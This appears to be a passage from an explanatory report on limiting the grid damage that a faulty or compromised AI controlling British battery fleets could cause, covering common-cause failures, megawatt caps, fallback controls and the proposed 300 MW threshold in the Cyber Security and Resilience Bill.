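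This is a small risk compared with others on the grid. NESO estimates that, under its recommended policy, frequency will fall to 48.8 Hz about once in 30 years. A failure that happens once in 20,000 years would hardly change that figure. However, it could black out the whole country, while most falls to 48.8 Hz would probably disconnect only a small share of customers.

The 5% is an assumption, and the true share could be much higher for copies of one AI. A broken cable or failed server affects only one group, but an error in the model affects every group that gives it similar data, because copies of a program usually make the same mistakes when given the same inputs.

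Failures would be too rare for operating records to show what share of them are common-cause. By the rule of three, an operator would have to see 60 failures, none of them common-cause, to show with 95% confidence that the share was below 5%. Seven groups that each fail on average once in 1,000 years would take about 8,600 years to produce 60 failures. Engineers would have to rely on simulations and on a careful search for anything the groups share.

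### Different models, staggered updates and separate hardware

The things to search include training data, the trained model, software libraries, computer hardware, cloud providers and update channels, all of which Thapa and colleagues count as part of the AI supply chain. A compromise anywhere in this chain can affect otherwise unrelated organisations. Thapa and colleagues point out that analysts who study only physical connections may not see how such a failure would spread.

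Using different models is the most direct remedy, but two are not enough. If three groups used one model and four used another, a fault in the first could leave the grid 5,143 MW short and a fault in the second 6,857 MW. For the cap to hold despite a fault in any one model, no model should control more than 900 MW, which requires seven models. Even these might share errors if their designers trained them on the same records. A cheaper arrangement would be for the AI to control one group and conventional programs to control the other six, although those programs would also need to differ from one another.

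The same reasoning applies to every shared component that could cause a sudden reversal. If an operator keeps each of its seven models below 900 MW but sends them all the same faulty meter data, all seven could still reverse at once.

Staggered updates limit the damage from a fault in new software, but they also delay fixes. If an attacker discovers a weakness and the operator updates one group a month, the last group remains exposed for six months. Operators could release urgent security fixes faster than performance improvements, but they would then have less time to find mistakes in the fixes.

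Independent computers protect against hardware failures and cloud outages, but not against a faulty model that runs on all of them. Separate hardware is more useful for enforcing limits. For example, a device from a different supplier, which the AI cannot control, could enforce the speed limit at each battery. If these devices fail 1% of the times they are needed, and their failures are independent of the AI's, the chance of an unrestrained reversal falls from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 2 million a year. The chance is higher if a single attack or faulty update can disable both the AI and the devices.

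### Idaho National Laboratory's assessment

Stewart and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory in the US assessed which uses of AI on the grid need the strictest controls. They considered how several kinds of attack or failure, such as false input data and a corrupted model, would affect different applications. They judged the effects by nine criteria, including the size and length of an outage, danger to life, and whether staff could still understand the system. They also rated the consequences of not using AI. Three applications appear in the examples for both assessments.

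| Application | Consequence if the AI fails or an attacker corrupts it | Consequence of not using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting when equipment needs maintenance | Lowest | Low |
| Finding faults on lines | Moderate to high | High |
| Autonomous real-time grid control | Highest | Moderate |

On these ratings, autonomous control has the worst balance of the three. The researchers do not oppose it, and argue that people may be too slow to manage an increasingly complex grid. But their reasoning supports giving AI more freedom to locate faults than to operate equipment.

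The ratings are limited as evidence because they reflect the researchers' judgement of the consequences of each failure, not how likely it is. The researchers also warn that the same application could rank differently at another company. Their example of autonomous control is AI that protects the grid and corrects faults in real time, which is more critical than choosing when batteries charge.

Stewart and colleagues recommend an off-switch that lets operators take over smoothly. If the AI's output falls outside normal limits or the AI reports low confidence, control should pass to people or to a cautious program with fixed rules, much as an aircraft's autopilot hands control back to the pilots. They also advise against giving one AI sole control of a critical function. Some utilities already run a watchdog program that monitors the AI's input data and processing time and raises an alert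 if either looks abnormal. Such a program would detect a broken data feed more easily than a wrong output to which the AI assigns high confidence.

They suggest releasing the AI in stages, with months of shadow operation, then human approval of each recommendation, and then automatic control of specific functions once the AI meets clear criteria, such as being right 99% of the time. A 99% threshold would be too lenient for balancing, because at NESO's rate of 200,000 instructions a month it would allow 2,000 wrong ones. Most would probably be harmless, but the threshold doesn't limit how much harm the worst could do.

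None of the ten recommendations sets a limit in megawatts. A fallback and an off-switch can shorten a failure, but on a grid where frequency can fall to 48.8 Hz in under a second, the operator also needs to limit the failure's initial size.

### Britain's 300 MW threshold

Britain currently has no law that sets cyber security requirements for companies that control many small devices. The Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill would introduce them, according to the UK government's factsheet *Large load controllers*, updated in March 2026. The requirements would apply to companies that could control at least 300 MW of smart appliances, such as car chargers and batteries. Capacity is counted at the manufacturer's rating, so a company with about 43,000 chargers of 7 kW each would reach the threshold even if few cars were charging.

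The threshold was not yet law at the end of November 2026. According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), the Commons debated the Lords' amendments to the Bill on 24 November, and the Lords were due to examine the Commons' changes on 7 December. Even after the Bill becomes an Act, ministers will need further legislation to bring this part into force, and they are considering a transitional period.

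The 300 MW threshold is also not a cap, since a company above it could keep growing if it managed its security risks and reported serious incidents. Companies would have to send a first report within 24 hours of learning of an incident and a fuller one within 72 hours. These reports would come far too late to help with the failure itself, but they could warn other companies that use the same software.

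The government's example is a company with 500 MW of flexible demand. Malware disables its control systems on a day when the grid is already under strain, demand drops suddenly, and automatic reserve has to correct the surplus. Better security might have prevented the attack, and earlier warning might have helped operators respond. The example does not cover whether the company should have been able to move 500 MW at once. It also involves an attacker, and the proposed duties concern the security of computer systems, so it is unclear whether a company would have to guard against an AI that made a bad decision without being attacked.

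A 300 MW threshold is reasonably cautious for one company, because fully reversing 300 MW of batteries would shift the balance by 600 MW, a third of an 1,800 MW secured loss. But four companies with 299 MW of batteries each would all be below the threshold, and together they could shift the balance by 2,392 MW.

Some of the Bill's other provisions could apply to a supplier that such companies share. The rules would cover an intermediary that is able and permitted to process or change a load controller's signals. Regulators could also designate suppliers as critical. This would place them under obligations comparable to those of essential services, according to RPC, the committee that reviews the government's cost estimates for new regulations. In the committee debate recorded in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting)* (2026), the minister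 called the test for designation "a very high bar". Before designating a supplier, regulators would have to consider whether they could manage the risk another way.

During that debate, on 5 February 2026, one MP warned that power, water and transport companies often use identical control equipment from very few manufacturers. A single weakness could therefore cause a "common mode failure across multiple sectors at the same time", even if every company had met its legal duties. The companies do not control the equipment's design, and manufacturers may not know where all of it is.

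The committee also considered a direct limit on how much disruption an incident at one company could cause. Amendment 10 would have stopped a managed service provider, a company that runs computer systems for others, from serving so many customers in one sector that an incident would be likely to disrupt the country significantly. Providers above that level would have had to reduce their customer numbers, if necessary by ending contracts. The opposition's spokesman thought the concern was legitimate but said there were reservations about interfering with customers' choice, and he did not want to restrict access to scarce security experts. The committee approved the clause without the amendment. The limit would have been hard to apply to the grid because it was based on the number of customers, and one customer might control 5 MW of batteries while another controlled 500 MW.

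### What a cap costs and how a shared supplier could defeat it

A cap makes the operator pay for several controllers, sets of computers and perhaps models instead of one of each. The alternative is to use one AI and buy enough reserve for the grid to survive its failure. NESO estimated that an extra 200 MW of fast reserve would cost £3.2 million a year. At that price, increasing the reserve from 1,800 MW to 12,000 MW would cost about £163 million a year. The present market also couldn't supply that much, since about 5,000 MW took part in the relevant auctions in early 2025.

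Another 200 MW of reserve might be worthwhile. The operator could then cover a loss of 2,000 MW, so each group could hold 1,000 MW and six groups would be enough. This would save money only if the seventh controller costs more than £3.2 million a year.

Separate controllers are also harder to coordinate. If each of the seven tries to correct a whole shortage, they will overshoot, like the ten fleets in the earlier example. The operator can prevent this by giving each group a fixed share, which would be about 71 MW for a shortage of 500 MW. But if two groups have empty batteries, the others will supply only 357 MW and the operator will have to find the rest elsewhere.

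A central program could adjust the shares according to how much charge each group has left, and choose the cheapest batteries across the country. This would recover much of the lost efficiency, but it would again give one program influence over all 6,000 MW. Engineers could reduce the danger by letting the program send only requests, which each group's own equipment would check against its speed limit and the local frequency.

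These measures assume that one operator can see the whole fleet. But seven companies could each own 857 MW of batteries, comply with a 900 MW cap, and buy their AI from the same supplier. One faulty update could then cause the full 12,000 MW swing. A cap on each supplier would address this, but it could also force companies to use a less reliable product once the best supplier reached its limit. A new supplier might also sell the same underlying model under another name.

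To enforce such a cap, a regulator would need to know which model, cloud provider and update channel each fleet depends on. techUK has called for a map of AI use in infrastructure, which could supply some of this information if it also recorded how many megawatts each system controls.
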